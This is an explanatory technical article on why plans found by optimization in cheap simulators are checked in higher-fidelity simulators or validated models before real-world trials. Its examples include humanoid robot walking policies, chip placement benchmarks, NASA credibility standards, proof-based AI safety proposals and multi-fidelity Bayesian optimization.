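# Checking candidate plans against higher-fidelity simulators before real-world trials

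## Why a plan found in a cheap model is tested in a costlier one

Engineers and scientists often use a computer to look for a good design or course of action. They write a model that scores candidates quickly, search a very large number of them, and keep the ones that score best. Before building or carrying out a winner, many teams test it in a slower simulation that they trust more, or with a physical mockup such as a scale model in a wind tunnel. Only the candidates that do well there go on to a real-world trial.

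The procedure has the same parts in every field, though the names differ. A *plan* is whatever the search proposes and someone may carry out: a control program for a robot, the shape of a wing, a molecule. The *cheap model* is the fast model in which the search runs, and V1 is a plan's score in it. The *check* is the costlier simulation or the mockup, and V2 is the plan's score there. *Promotion* means sending a plan from the cheap model to the check. V1 and V2 are both estimates of the plan's *true value*, μ, which is how well it would do in reality.

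### A walking robot, from search to hardware

For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the plan is a control policy, here a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs a target angle for each joint a hundred times a second. In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) released software for the whole process, from searching for a policy to running it on the robot, and used it on two humanoid robots, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall.

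The search runs in Isaac Gym, an Nvidia physics simulator that uses graphics processors to simulate 8,192 copies of the robot at once. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a training program tries out motions, computes a reward (V1) for keeping to the commanded speed, stepping in rhythm and moving smoothly, and adjusts the network to increase that reward. Gu and colleagues then test the trained policy in MuJoCo, another simulator, which in their setup runs on ordinary processors and is slower but more accurate. They had tuned MuJoCo beforehand by making the simulated and real legs follow the same sine wave and comparing the joint movements. In MuJoCo the policy has to cross flat ground and then uneven terrain much harder than the training ground. The last test is on physical robots, and both walked without further training.

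Gu and colleagues did not report how many policies failed in MuJoCo or on the robots, so their result shows that the route can work but not how much the check contributed. Other projects have since adopted the same order. In *From Language to Locomotion* (2025), the policy goes from Isaac Gym, for speed, to MuJoCo, for more realistic dynamics, and then to a commercial humanoid. *Booster Gym* (2025) also tests policies in MuJoCo before using the robot. For *Walk the PLANC* (2026), the researchers ran every final policy in a separate MuJoCo environment, with its own settings for dynamics, contact and motor response, before moving to hardware.

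Finding a plan takes far more simulation runs than checking one, so each run of the check can use more computing time. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, trained walking policies for three humanoids on flat ground in under 15 to 30 minutes each, on two consumer graphics cards. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained policies for a four-legged robot inside a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. Each policy took about two hours on a 2017 laptop, without a graphics card. Each training run covered about 205 million simulated steps, or 47 days of walking, so 20 seconds of walking took three to five hundredths of a second to simulate. To check a policy, Singh scored it in MuJoCo over 96 episodes of 20 seconds, about half an hour of simulated walking.

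A 20-second trial on a real robot takes at least 20 seconds, and somebody has to stand by to catch the machine and set it up again. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that learning needs tens of millions of interactions, which would take months on hardware, with wear, falls and constant supervision. Thirty million steps of walking at a hundred a second would take only three and a half days, so most of those months presumably go on falls, resets and repairs. Either way, searching for a plan on the robot itself is impractical.

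The same simulator can be the cheap model in one project and the check in another. Humanoid-Gym uses MuJoCo as its check, while Zakka and colleagues search in a version of MuJoCo that was rewritten for graphics processors and differs slightly from the original.

### Why the search finds the model's errors

For any plan, V1 equals μ plus some error. The search cannot separate the two, so it keeps the plan with the highest V1. A plan can score high because it is good or because the model overestimates it.

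Suppose a thousand walking policies each have a true score of 50 out of 100, and the low-fidelity model is off by up to 20 points either way. Its errors average zero, so by the usual measure the model is unbiased. The top-ranked policy will still score close to 70, and its entire lead is error. When the policies differ in quality, the effect is weaker but remains, and the top-scoring plans are on average both better and more overrated than the rest. The size of the overstatement depends on the number of candidates and the spread of the errors. The harm from underestimates is less visible, because a good plan that scores low is dropped from the search.

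A plan that scores well because the model is wrong about it is an *exploit*. Nobody has to intend an exploit, and a blind search produces them as readily as a clever one. Reinforcement learning changes the policy little by little in whatever direction raises the score, so it can eventually produce motions far from ordinary behaviour, for which nobody has compared the model with a real robot.

This happened in Singh's experiment. He rebuilt a published learned simulator three times from a recording of 200 seconds of walking, then trained one policy in each copy and another in the simulator that the original developers had released. In the simulators they were trained in, the three policies from the rebuilt copies had higher returns (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than the policy from the released simulator (2.07). In a separate MuJoCo model of the robot, all three fell in every one of 80 episodes, while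 the policy from the released simulator fell in 10%.

The rebuilt simulators rarely produced falls because the recording they learned from contains none. At most 0.2% of their simulated episodes ended in a fall. The failed policies also reached states and issued commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy known to walk. Singh tested no physical robot and built the MuJoCo model himself, and returns from different simulators are not strictly comparable. But these limitations are unlikely to explain the falls, since the original developers' policy fell only once in 80 episodes of the same MuJoCo model.

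Those rebuilt simulators accurately predicted held-out recordings of normal walking. But a model can be accurate for the recorded gait and badly wrong about a gait that a search finds, so *fidelity* here means how closely a model's predictions match reality for the plans being considered. Heavy computation and fine detail are signs of fidelity, but they are sometimes misleading.

### Noise and systematic error

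Some of the error in a score is random noise. Each simulated episode starts from a slightly different posture, with different pushes and different sensor readings, so the same policy scores differently from run to run. Repetition takes care of this. If a policy falls in 10% of episodes, a test of 80 episodes measures that rate with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and a test of 8,000 brings it down to about 0.34. In general the average of *n* runs is

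average V1 = μ + b + noise of about σ/√n

where σ is the spread between single runs and *b* is the systematic error, the part that is the same every time. As *n* grows the noise term vanishes and the average settles on μ + b, which may be a long way from μ.

Bao and colleagues list the sources of *b* in walking robots. Simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque, whereas a real one responds late and has limits on voltage and heat. Policies trained in such a simulator tend to be too aggressive or badly timed, and they become unstable on the real robot. Errors also come from how the simulator models the mass and balance of each limb and the stiffness and friction of the ground, from sensor data that is cleaner than any real sensor provides, and from the numerical method that solves the equations. More training episodes in the same simulator would repeat these errors.

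Rerunning the winning plan in the cheap model under fresh random conditions is still worthwhile, because it takes very little computation and removes the part of the plan's lead that came from luck. It does not remove the model error *b*, and a search that averages over many episodes selects for *b*. Detecting this requires a model with different errors, which is the reason to use another simulator or a mockup instead of running the first model longer.

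As a partial remedy, robot builders vary the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next, a technique called domain randomization. Gu and colleagues drew the friction from a range of 0.1 to 2.0, added or removed up to 5 kilograms of load, and delayed commands by up to 10 milliseconds. A policy that depends on one exact value of friction then scores badly, so the search drops it. But this works only for quantities that someone thought to vary, and only if the range includes the real value. Randomizing the settings can't add an effect that the simulator's equations leave out, such as the way carpet gives underfoot.

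### What the check can catch

The check accepts a plan when V2 exceeds some threshold. A *false pass* is a plan that passes the check but fails in reality.

Suppose a policy works only if motors respond instantly, and it has a V1 of 90, a true value of 40, and a passing threshold of 70. A simulator with realistic motors might give it a V2 of 45 and reject it. Another simulator, just as slow and detailed but with the same ideal motors as the first model, might give it 88 and pass it. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how much the second simulator's errors differ from the first model's, and running time is a poor guide to that.

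The scoring rule can cause a false pass as easily as the physics can. Singh first ranked nine simulators by the reward their policies earned in MuJoCo, using the reward from the training code. The simulators in third and fourth place had policies that stood still, ignoring every command, and so never fell. He then added a score for following the commanded speed and direction, on which the developers' walking policy gets 0.942 and standing still gets 0.069.

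### Gate or feedback

A team can use V2 as a *gate* or for *feedback*. With a gate, the team uses the result only to decide whether the plan goes forward, and never returns it to the search. With feedback, the team returns the result to the search to correct the model used there, train the policy further or choose the next candidates.

Engineering optimization has long used models both as gates and in combination. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes filtering, adaptation and fusion. Filtering is close to a gate, since it uses a low-fidelity score to decide whether to run the high-fidelity model. Adaptation uses high-fidelity results to correct the low-fidelity model as the work proceeds, and fusion merges the outputs of both into one estimate. Combining is more common. In *Review of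 multi-fidelity models* (2016), 105 of the 157 papers surveyed built a single model from results at several levels of fidelity. Peherstorfer and colleagues want multifidelity methods to guarantee the accuracy that the high-fidelity model alone would have given, but that guarantee would apply only to V2 and would not limit the distance from V2 to μ.

Feedback makes better use of the higher-fidelity runs, but once the search can respond to V2, it can also find the check's errors, and a high V2 starts to mean as little as a high V1 did. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) trains a robot's policy first in a simplified simulator and then, by imitation, in a fuller MuJoCo model that engineers have validated against the hardware. This may well be the best way to get a robot walking, but it makes MuJoCo part of the search, so the first independent test is on the robot. A gate can also turn into feedback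 unintentionally. Zakka and colleagues point out that designing a reward is an iterative process of training, looking at odd behaviour and training again. A developer who keeps changing the reward after failed checks until something passes is manually carrying information from the check to the search.

Feedback also provides information only about the situations in which somebody collected data. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a simulator with measurements from the real robot and then retrains the policy in it. The simulator and the robot differed most when walking backwards. The original policy failed outright at this task, so the hardware data did not cover the states that mattered, and policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same ways as before.

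### Proofs about a model of the world

The gap between model and reality also limits a proposal for making AI systems safe by proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers supply a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it does. Such a proof can cover every case in the model, which no number of simulated trials can do, but it may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. In the paper's simplest case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe over those steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that guarantees only 37%. The ε must also hold for the steps that this particular policy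 takes, and an error rate measured on ordinary behaviour may be far too low for a plan found by search. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include its own uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. I see no problem with the second answer, but the model still has to be built, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls such models challenging to construct.

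ARIA, the British research agency that funds work on such proofs, announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it was moving from the control of physical systems towards a wider range of uses, including verifying software and hardware. It did so because AI was advancing faster than expected and results in information technology come sooner. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, still describes guarantees relative to a formal model. As proofs grow, she writes, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The programme also calls for monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a verifiable model as they act. Both approaches could reveal errors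 in the model after the proof is done, but too late to help if a plan's first error is also its worst.

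## Deciding which model deserves to be the check

Before any plan depends on a model, a team can look for the model's errors by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, which engineers call *validation*. One simulator can be much slower and more detailed than another without giving answers closer to reality, so validation is useful even when the choice of check looks obvious.

### Comparing both models with real outcomes

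The first step is to state the quantity to predict, such as how often the robot falls in 20 seconds on wet grass at one metre per second. Both simulators can predict that number, and somebody can count the falls, whereas "how well the robot walks" is too vague to compare with anything. The quantity should also be the one used to decide whether the plan goes ahead. A simulator may predict joint angles to within a degree and still be poor at predicting falls, which can depend on a few milliseconds of foot contact.

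The team then collects real outcomes. For the walking robot, this might mean running twenty policies on the machine, including some bad ones, because good policies alone cannot show whether a simulator can separate good from bad. The measurements also contain errors. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Do and Zhang, 2023), a review of design methods that combine low- and high-fidelity models, treats experiments as the ground truth but notes uncertainty from manufacturing, operation and measurement. Repeating some of the trials shows how much the real result varies between runs of the same policy.

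Both models have to predict these outcomes without access to the results, and the team cannot validate a model with data used to tune it. For example, Gu and colleagues tuned MuJoCo on a sine wave, so a close match on that sine wave is weak evidence that MuJoCo can predict walking on uneven ground. The team needs the lower-fidelity model's predictions to learn whether the higher-fidelity model is better and by how much. If the two have similar errors in the same trials, the higher-fidelity model adds little.

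The last step is to record the conditions that the trials covered, such as speeds, surfaces and loads. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this range the *domain of validation*, the region enclosing all the inputs for which the model agreed acceptably with the measurements. That region also contains many points that nobody tested. A policy found by search can stay within the tested speeds and surfaces but move in a way that none of the twenty policies did. The record should therefore also describe the plans, for example by the joint speeds and contact forces they produced.

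All this assumes that the software correctly solves the equations its developers chose, which engineers check in a separate step called *verification*. In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) advises teams to finish verification first and calls the reverse order highly risky. Otherwise the team may mistake a programming error for wrong physics when the results don't match reality, and even results that do match may hide errors.

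### Why cost and detail do not settle the matter

Programs that compute airflow or mechanical stress divide space into small cells, called a mesh, and solve the equations approximately in each cell. Smaller cells bring the answer closer to the exact solution of those equations. Suppose a wing's real drag is 100 units and the exact solution of the chosen equations is 112. A coarse mesh might give 105, a medium one 110 and a fine one 111.9. The answers settle as the mesh gets finer, but the coarse mesh is closest to the real drag because its approximation error partly cancels the error in the equations. NASA warns that a stable numerical solution can still be inaccurate, and that only comparing it with measurements can establish its accuracy.

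Adding physics has a similar weakness, because each new effect brings constants that somebody has to measure. A detailed model of ground contact needs the ground's stiffness and damping. If those values are guessed, it may predict worse than a simple model whose single friction number came from tests.

Running time is even weaker evidence of a model's accuracy. Do and Zhang cite a car-crash simulation that took 36 to 160 hours and an analysis of a five-storey steel frame that took 23 days to cover five seconds of an earthquake, but these times don't show that real cars and buildings behave as computed. Their review also counts both experiments and runs of a slow model as "high-fidelity data". That is enough for an optimization method, which only needs better data than the fast model provides, but it leaves out the comparison between the slow model and the experiment.

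Some detail is irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Informed Fidelity Management for Speeding Up Robotics Simulation*, Tallavajhula, Kim and colleagues (2019) simulated a truck-unloading robot whose arm has 45 flexible suction plungers. Their simulator modelled the plungers fully only while the robot was picking up boxes, and let only the boxes near the robot move. It ran up to three times faster than the fully detailed version, and they reported no loss in the quality of the results. This suggests that the task did not need the extra detail, though they compared the speeds of two simulations and did not compare either with a real truck. Because boxes further back stay fixed, a policy optimized in this simulator could still learn to push against a stack that would topple in reality.

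In drug screening, a costlier scoring method has even done worse than a cheaper one.

### Measuring whether a model ranks plans correctly

A model that overstates every plan by ten points still puts them in the right order, and a team choosing among candidates mostly needs the order. *Rank correlation* measures this. The team ranks the plans once by the model's score and once by the real outcome, takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each plan, and computes

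ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for *n* plans without ties. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. If a simulator ranks five policies correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, four of the differences are 1 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That sounds impressive, but of the 120 ways to order five policies, eight give 0.8 or more, so a simulator that guessed would do as well about one time in fifteen. Five policies are too few.

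Ranking plans correctly is also not enough for a gate with a fixed threshold. If a simulator overstates every score by ten points, it passes every plan that falls short of the threshold by less than ten. A validation should therefore report the typical error near the threshold along with ρ. Some researchers publish correlations between simulated and real results for robot policies.

Computer-chip design shows how much the choice of check depends on the quantity being predicted. A placement program decides where the parts of a chip go. The chip's speed and power become known only after several more design steps, so the program usually optimizes an early estimate of wire length. The usual estimate is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), calculated by drawing a box around each group of connected pins and adding up half the perimeters. A quicker version, macro HPWL, counts only the large blocks,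 such as memories.

In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked whether better estimates lead to better chips. They ran six AI-based placement programs on 20 circuits and took the layouts through the remaining steps with OpenROAD, an open-source set of chip-design tools. The table gives some of their results relative to OpenROAD's own placement program, which always scores 1. Lower scores are better. Total lateness is the sum of how late signals arrive on all the paths that miss their deadline.

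| Program | Macro HPWL | HPWL | Final wire length | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.027 | 1.099 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 0.976 | 1.024 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.892 | 0.950 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.044 | 1.097 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 0.974 | 1.059 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.119 | 1.148 | 0.978 |

WireMask-EA has the best macro HPWL, 35% below OpenROAD's, but its final wires are 10% longer. MaskPlace has by far the worst macro HPWL but the least lateness. Across these six rows, the rank correlation with final wire length is 0.31 for macro HPWL and 0.89 for HPWL. The correlation between HPWL and lateness is −0.71, so programs with shorter estimated wires tended to produce later signals. With only six rows, the negative sign may be partly chance. In their own correlations, Wang and colleagues found that HPWL follows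 final wire length closely, but final wire length is only weakly related to timing. HPWL is therefore a good way to estimate wire length but not speed.

On one processor design, AutoDMP's wires were 17% shorter than OpenROAD's, but its total lateness was more than three times as high. Wang and colleagues explain that the design software added fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that help signals arrive on time, and that reducing total wire length can neglect the few paths that limit the chip's speed. When they used the programs to place the small standard cells, DREAMPlace's estimated wire length (HPWL) was 2% lower than OpenROAD's, but its lateness was 4.7 times as high.

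Nobody manufactured these chips, and the final figures come from OpenROAD's software. The study therefore compares a V1 with a V2 but doesn't show how closely V2 matches a working chip. OpenROAD also supplied the baseline program and the later design steps, and those steps may have favoured the baseline's layouts.

### Why the correlation drops among the best plans

Suppose a team validates a model on a broad mix of plans and finds a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and the true values. The team then uses the model to search for plans and keeps the top 1%. Among those plans the correlation is much lower, even if the model is no less accurate on them than on the rest. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. The selected plans all have similar scores, so differences in score can account for little of the remaining variation in true value.

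The size of the drop follows from a short calculation with *r*, the ordinary correlation between V1 and μ among all plans. Put both on a scale where their spread, the standard deviation, is 1. The part of μ that V1 predicts then has a spread of r, and the unpredicted part has a spread of √(1 − r²). Let *u* be the ratio of the spread of V1 among the selected plans to its spread among all plans. Selection shrinks the predicted part to r·u. It leaves the unpredicted part alone, because the search could not see it. The new correlation is the spread of the predicted part divided by the total spread:

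r' = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top 1% gives a u of about 0.31. With r = 0.8, the predicted part shrinks from 0.8 to 0.25 while the unpredicted part stays at 0.6, so r' is about 0.38. Keeping the top 10% would give an r' of 0.48, and keeping the top 0.1% would give 0.33. Even for an excellent model, the correlation falls from 0.95 to about 0.69 among the top 1%. Rank correlation drops similarly.

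A second model's correlation with μ falls less among the selected plans, provided that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Choosing the top 1% by V1 leaves the true values with about 65% of their original spread, so u is 0.65 for the second model instead of 0.31. If V2 has a correlation of 0.9 with μ among all plans, its correlation among the selected plans is about 0.80. If V2 is only as accurate as V1, at 0.8, its correlation among the selected plans is still about 0.65, compared with 0.38 for V1. A team choosing a check may therefore gain more from unrelated errors than from a modest improvement in accuracy.

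The formula's estimates are too optimistic for plans found by search. The formula assumes that the model's errors are no larger for the top plans than for the others, and that the top plans come from the population the team measured. But a search can produce plans unlike any in that population, as Singh's did, and the correlation measured on ordinary plans may be no guide to the model's accuracy on these.

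The remedy is to put some optimized plans into the validation set, but measuring a correlation among them takes many real trials. With 30 optimized plans and a measured correlation of 0.38, the 95% confidence interval runs roughly from 0.02 to 0.65. It is easier to measure how much a model overstates the plans' results on average. If its errors vary by about 10 points from plan to plan, the average error over ten optimized plans has a standard error of about 3 points. An overstatement of 15 points for optimized plans and none for ordinary ones would then stand out. Records of optimized plans already carried out can supply some of these outcomes without new trials.

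### What credibility standards require

NASA first issued its standard as an interim document in 2006, after a review that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version has 43 requirements, including recording what a model is for, verifying and validating it, and recording the domain of validation. When a team uses the model outside that domain, it has to label the results with a warning that gives how the use exceeds the domain, by how much, and the likely consequences.

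NASA grades the evidence for a model's validation from 0 to 4. Level 2 requires agreement with measurements from a similar system, and level 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment. For level 4, the model must agree with the real system in its operating environment, over the full range of operation and for every predicted quantity. Results from a higher-fidelity model can replace measurements if that model meets the conditions of the same level. This rule is sensible because it requires the higher-fidelity model to be validated before it is used to check a simpler one.

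NASA's standard requires a model's level of quality to be determined and reported, but sets no minimum. A model counts as agreeing with measurements if their uncertainty ranges overlap at all, so a very uncertain model can easily meet this criterion. NASA also rates how strongly a model influences a decision, and the rating falls from "controlling" to "significant" when credible results from another model are available. The rating does not depend on whether the two models have different errors.

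None of the 43 requirements calls for validation on optimized plans. The warning rule comes closest, but it applies only when a model is used outside its validated domain, and a plan may exploit the model's errors inside that domain. A project that follows the standard can still add such a test, because NASA leaves the acceptance criteria to the project.

For road vehicles, the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted an international regulation on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk and keep monitoring it in service. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed companion technical regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs'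 *ADS* (2026), combines virtual tests with track and real-road tests.

The criteria are less clear about how to treat a driving system that its developers tuned in the same simulator that later supplies evidence for its approval. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft after a workshop in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a refined version as due in September. In the meantime, a manufacturer can choose track tests from the situations in which tuning raised the simulated score most, because that is where the system is most likely to be exploiting errors in the simulator.

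## Bayesian optimization with cheap and costly models

In the methods described so far, the search finishes in a fast, low-fidelity model before any plan is checked in a slow, high-fidelity one. *Bayesian optimization* can combine these two stages. It fits a statistical model to all the scores collected so far, uses the fit to choose the next plan to run, and refits after each result. The ordinary version runs every plan in the slow model, while the multi-fidelity version also chooses which model to use for each run. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) is meant for problems where even the fast model takes long enough that each run must be chosen carefully. With a simulator as fast as Isaac Gym, a team can simply run every candidate plan.

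### Gaussian processes

The statistical model is usually a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the score of an untested plan from the scores of similar plans and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. It assumes that similar plans have similar scores. A formula called the *kernel* turns the distance *d* between two plans into a correlation *r* between their scores. One common kernel is

r = exp(−d² / 2h²)

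where the length *h* sets how quickly the correlation fades. The software estimates *h* from the data.

Suppose that scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 before any run, that h is 0.1, and that one noise-free run at x = 0.5 gives a score of 10. The prediction elsewhere is 10r, with a standard deviation of 10√(1 − r²). At x = 0.6 this gives 6.1 with a standard deviation of 8.0. At x = 0.8 the correlation is only 0.01, so the prediction is back to about 0 with the full standard deviation of 10. For many runs the same calculation takes a matrix form:

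prediction = kᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹y

Here *y* lists the observed scores, *K* holds the covariances among them, *k* holds their covariances with the new plan's score, and η² is the noise variance. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long.

The standard deviation describes uncertainty about the simulator's output for an untested plan. It does not include the simulator's error, so it can be close to zero for a plan whose simulated performance is much better than its real performance.

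### Linking the two models

In 2000 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a simple link between two levels:

f_high(x) = ρ·f_low(x) + δ(x)

The factor ρ rescales the cheap model's scores, and δ is the remaining discrepancy, which has its own Gaussian process. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) first fits a Gaussian process to the cheap runs, then estimates ρ and δ from the costly runs and the cheap model's predicted scores for the same plans. Because it uses predicted scores, the team does not have to run both models on the same plans. The method saves costly runs when δ is simpler than f_high.

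A standard test problem comes from the engineer Alexander Forrester, whose work with colleagues Do and Zhang count among the papers that turned the field from local corrections to models of the whole design space. A plan is a single number x between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better:

f_high(x) = (6x − 2)² sin(12x − 4)

f_low(x) = 0.5·f_high(x) + 10(x − 0.5) − 5

| x | Cheap score | Costly score |
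|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.49 | 3.03 |
| 0.09 | −9.33 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | −4.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.76 | −5.41 | −6.02 |
| 1 | 7.91 | 15.83 |

The low-fidelity model's best plan is near x = 0.09, which scores only −0.5 in the high-fidelity model (lower is better). A team that searched around this plan in the high-fidelity model would end up near x = 0.14, with a score of about −1.0, and miss the best plan, which is near x = 0.76 and scores −6.0.

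Suppose the team instead runs the costly model at 0, 0.5 and 1. These three scores alone give no hint of the optimum. A parabola through them has its lowest point near x = 0.31, where the costly model gives about 0. But the team also knows the cheap scores, and if δ is a straight line a + bx, the three runs give three equations:

3.03 = −8.49ρ + a

0.91 = −4.55ρ + a + 0.5b

15.83 = 7.91ρ + a + b

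Apart from rounding, the solution is ρ = 2, a = 20 and b = −20, so δ(x) = 20 − 20x. The corrected curve 2·f_low(x) + 20 − 20x has its minimum of −6.0 near x = 0.76. The nearest high-fidelity run was more than 0.2 away from that point.

This problem is unusually easy because the low-fidelity function is a rescaled copy of the high-fidelity one plus a straight line. A Gaussian process does not assume that δ is straight, so it would need a few more high-fidelity runs. If the low-fidelity function had no dip near 0.76, δ would have to include the dip and would be about as hard to learn as f_high.

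### Choosing the next plan and the model to run it in

After each fit, the software gives every possible run a value and picks the highest. A common measure is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a plan would beat the best costly score so far, counting zero if it does not. For a best score *B*, a prediction *m* and a standard deviation *s*, with lower scores better,

EI = (B − m)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), where z = (B − m)/s

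and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. Suppose B is 0.9. A plan predicted at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected improvement of 0.40. A plan predicted at 2 with a standard deviation of 3 has 0.73, so the software tries the second plan first, even though its predicted score is worse.

To choose the level as well, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, multiply the expected improvement by the correlation between the two models' scores for that plan, then divide by the cost of the run. The correlation depends on what the fit still leaves uncertain. If s_low is the standard deviation of the cheap score and s_δ that of the discrepancy, and the two are independent, the correlation is

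ρ·s_low / √(ρ²·s_low² + s_δ²)

If ρ = 2, s_low = 3, s_δ = 2 and a cheap run costs a tenth as much as a costly one, the correlation is 0.95 and the cheap run is worth 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 times as much per unit of cost. After some cheap runs nearby, s_low might fall to 0.05. The correlation is then 0.05 and the cheap run is worth only half as much per unit of cost, so the software chooses the costly model. After each run, it adds the score to the data, refits both Gaussian processes and values every possible run again, until the budget is gone.

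Other rules value a run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the best achievable score, again per unit of cost. Lu and colleagues choose the plan first and then the fidelity level, which makes the calculation smaller and the method easier to analyse.

### What the guarantees assume

Researchers measure these methods by *regret*, the difference between the best score available at the top level and the top-level score of the plan that the method returns. Kandasamy and colleagues proved a limit on regret for a method that relies on a known bound ζ on the gap between the models:

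|f_high(x) − f_low(x)| ≤ ζ for every plan x

Higher scores are better. For each plan, the algorithm computes an optimistic value from each model, adds ζ to the cheap model's value, and keeps the lower of the two. It then picks the plan with the highest kept value. If that plan's score in the cheap model is already known precisely enough, the algorithm runs the plan in the costly model. Otherwise, it runs the plan in the cheap model.

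If a plan's cheap and costly scores never differ by more than ζ, the cheap model can rule out any plan whose cheap score is more than ζ below the best costly score. Most of the costly runs then go to a set of plans slightly larger than the set that remains. If this larger set covers 4% of the design space, the upper bound on regret is roughly a fifth of the bound for ordinary Bayesian optimization, ignoring constant factors and assuming a large enough budget.

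A single bound for all plans can be far too loose for some of them. In the Forrester problem, the largest gap between the two models is 11.5, at x = 0, so ζ has to be at least 11.5 everywhere. The low-fidelity model can then exclude only the plans above about x = 0.95, even though the two models differ by only 0.6 at the optimum. Lu and colleagues criticize the uniform bound for this reason and derive a confidence limit from the model with ρ and δ. Their limit requires the two levels to have that form, with a ρ that varies linearly with x. They also note that the standard deviation from the two-step fit covers only δ, so using it alone makes the prediction look too certain because it omits the errors in ρ and in the low-fidelity model's predicted scores.

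If ζ is too small, the algorithm can permanently discard the best plan because the low-fidelity model scores it too low. Kandasamy and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is rarely known in practice. Their software starts with a small value, and when it finds a larger gap between the two models, it sets ζ to twice that gap. But it can find a gap only for plans it has run in the high-fidelity model, and it may never run a plan there that the low-fidelity model scores far too low.

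In their experiments, the method coped with a very poor cheap model, the negative of the costly function, which made the best plans look worst. The method did worse than ordinary optimization at first, because the cheap runs were wasted, but eventually reached a low regret. They also tried the usual way to promote candidates, which is to search the cheap model thoroughly and then run the best plans in the costly model in order of their cheap scores. This simpler procedure often got stuck around the cheap model's optimum and hardly improved once the costly runs began.

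### Limiting the damage from an unreliable cheap model

Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, showed that a poor cheap model can do lasting harm. They optimized a six-variable test function with the help of a second source that cost a fifth as much per query. When this source was a biased version of the target, the multi-fidelity method converged faster than ordinary Bayesian optimization. When it was an unrelated function, the multi-fidelity method never reached the ordinary method's low regret because it kept querying the useless source.

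Their remedy, rMFBO, can be added to any multi-fidelity method based on Gaussian processes. In each round the multi-fidelity method proposes a run, and a second, conservative optimizer proposes a run in the costly model. The software accepts the multi-fidelity proposal only if it meets two conditions:

1. The joint model of both levels already predicts the costly score of the conservative proposal with a standard deviation of at most c₁.
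2. The multi-fidelity proposal offers enough information per unit of cost, at least c₂.

Otherwise the software carries out the conservative run. When it accepts the multi-fidelity proposal, it skips the conservative run and gives the conservative optimizer the joint model's predicted score for that run. Because of the first condition, this prediction should be close to the real score, which keeps the conservative optimizer near the path ordinary optimization would have taken.

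Mikkola and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much rMFBO's regret can exceed that of ordinary optimization when rMFBO's budget is larger by one costly run. The bound holds with high probability if the functions come from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. It contains the factor d^(T+1) for *d* design variables and *T* costly runs. With six variables and ten runs this factor is about 360 million, and Mikkola and colleagues call the bound useful only in the first rounds.

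The evidence for longer searches therefore comes from experiments, each repeated 100 times. On a two-variable function whose low-fidelity version had a large wave added to it, rMFBO did about as well as ordinary optimization and consistently better than the unprotected methods. In another test, with three sources of varying quality, the unprotected methods spent around 40% of their queries on sources that were irrelevant or not worth the resources they used, while rMFBO largely avoided such sources.

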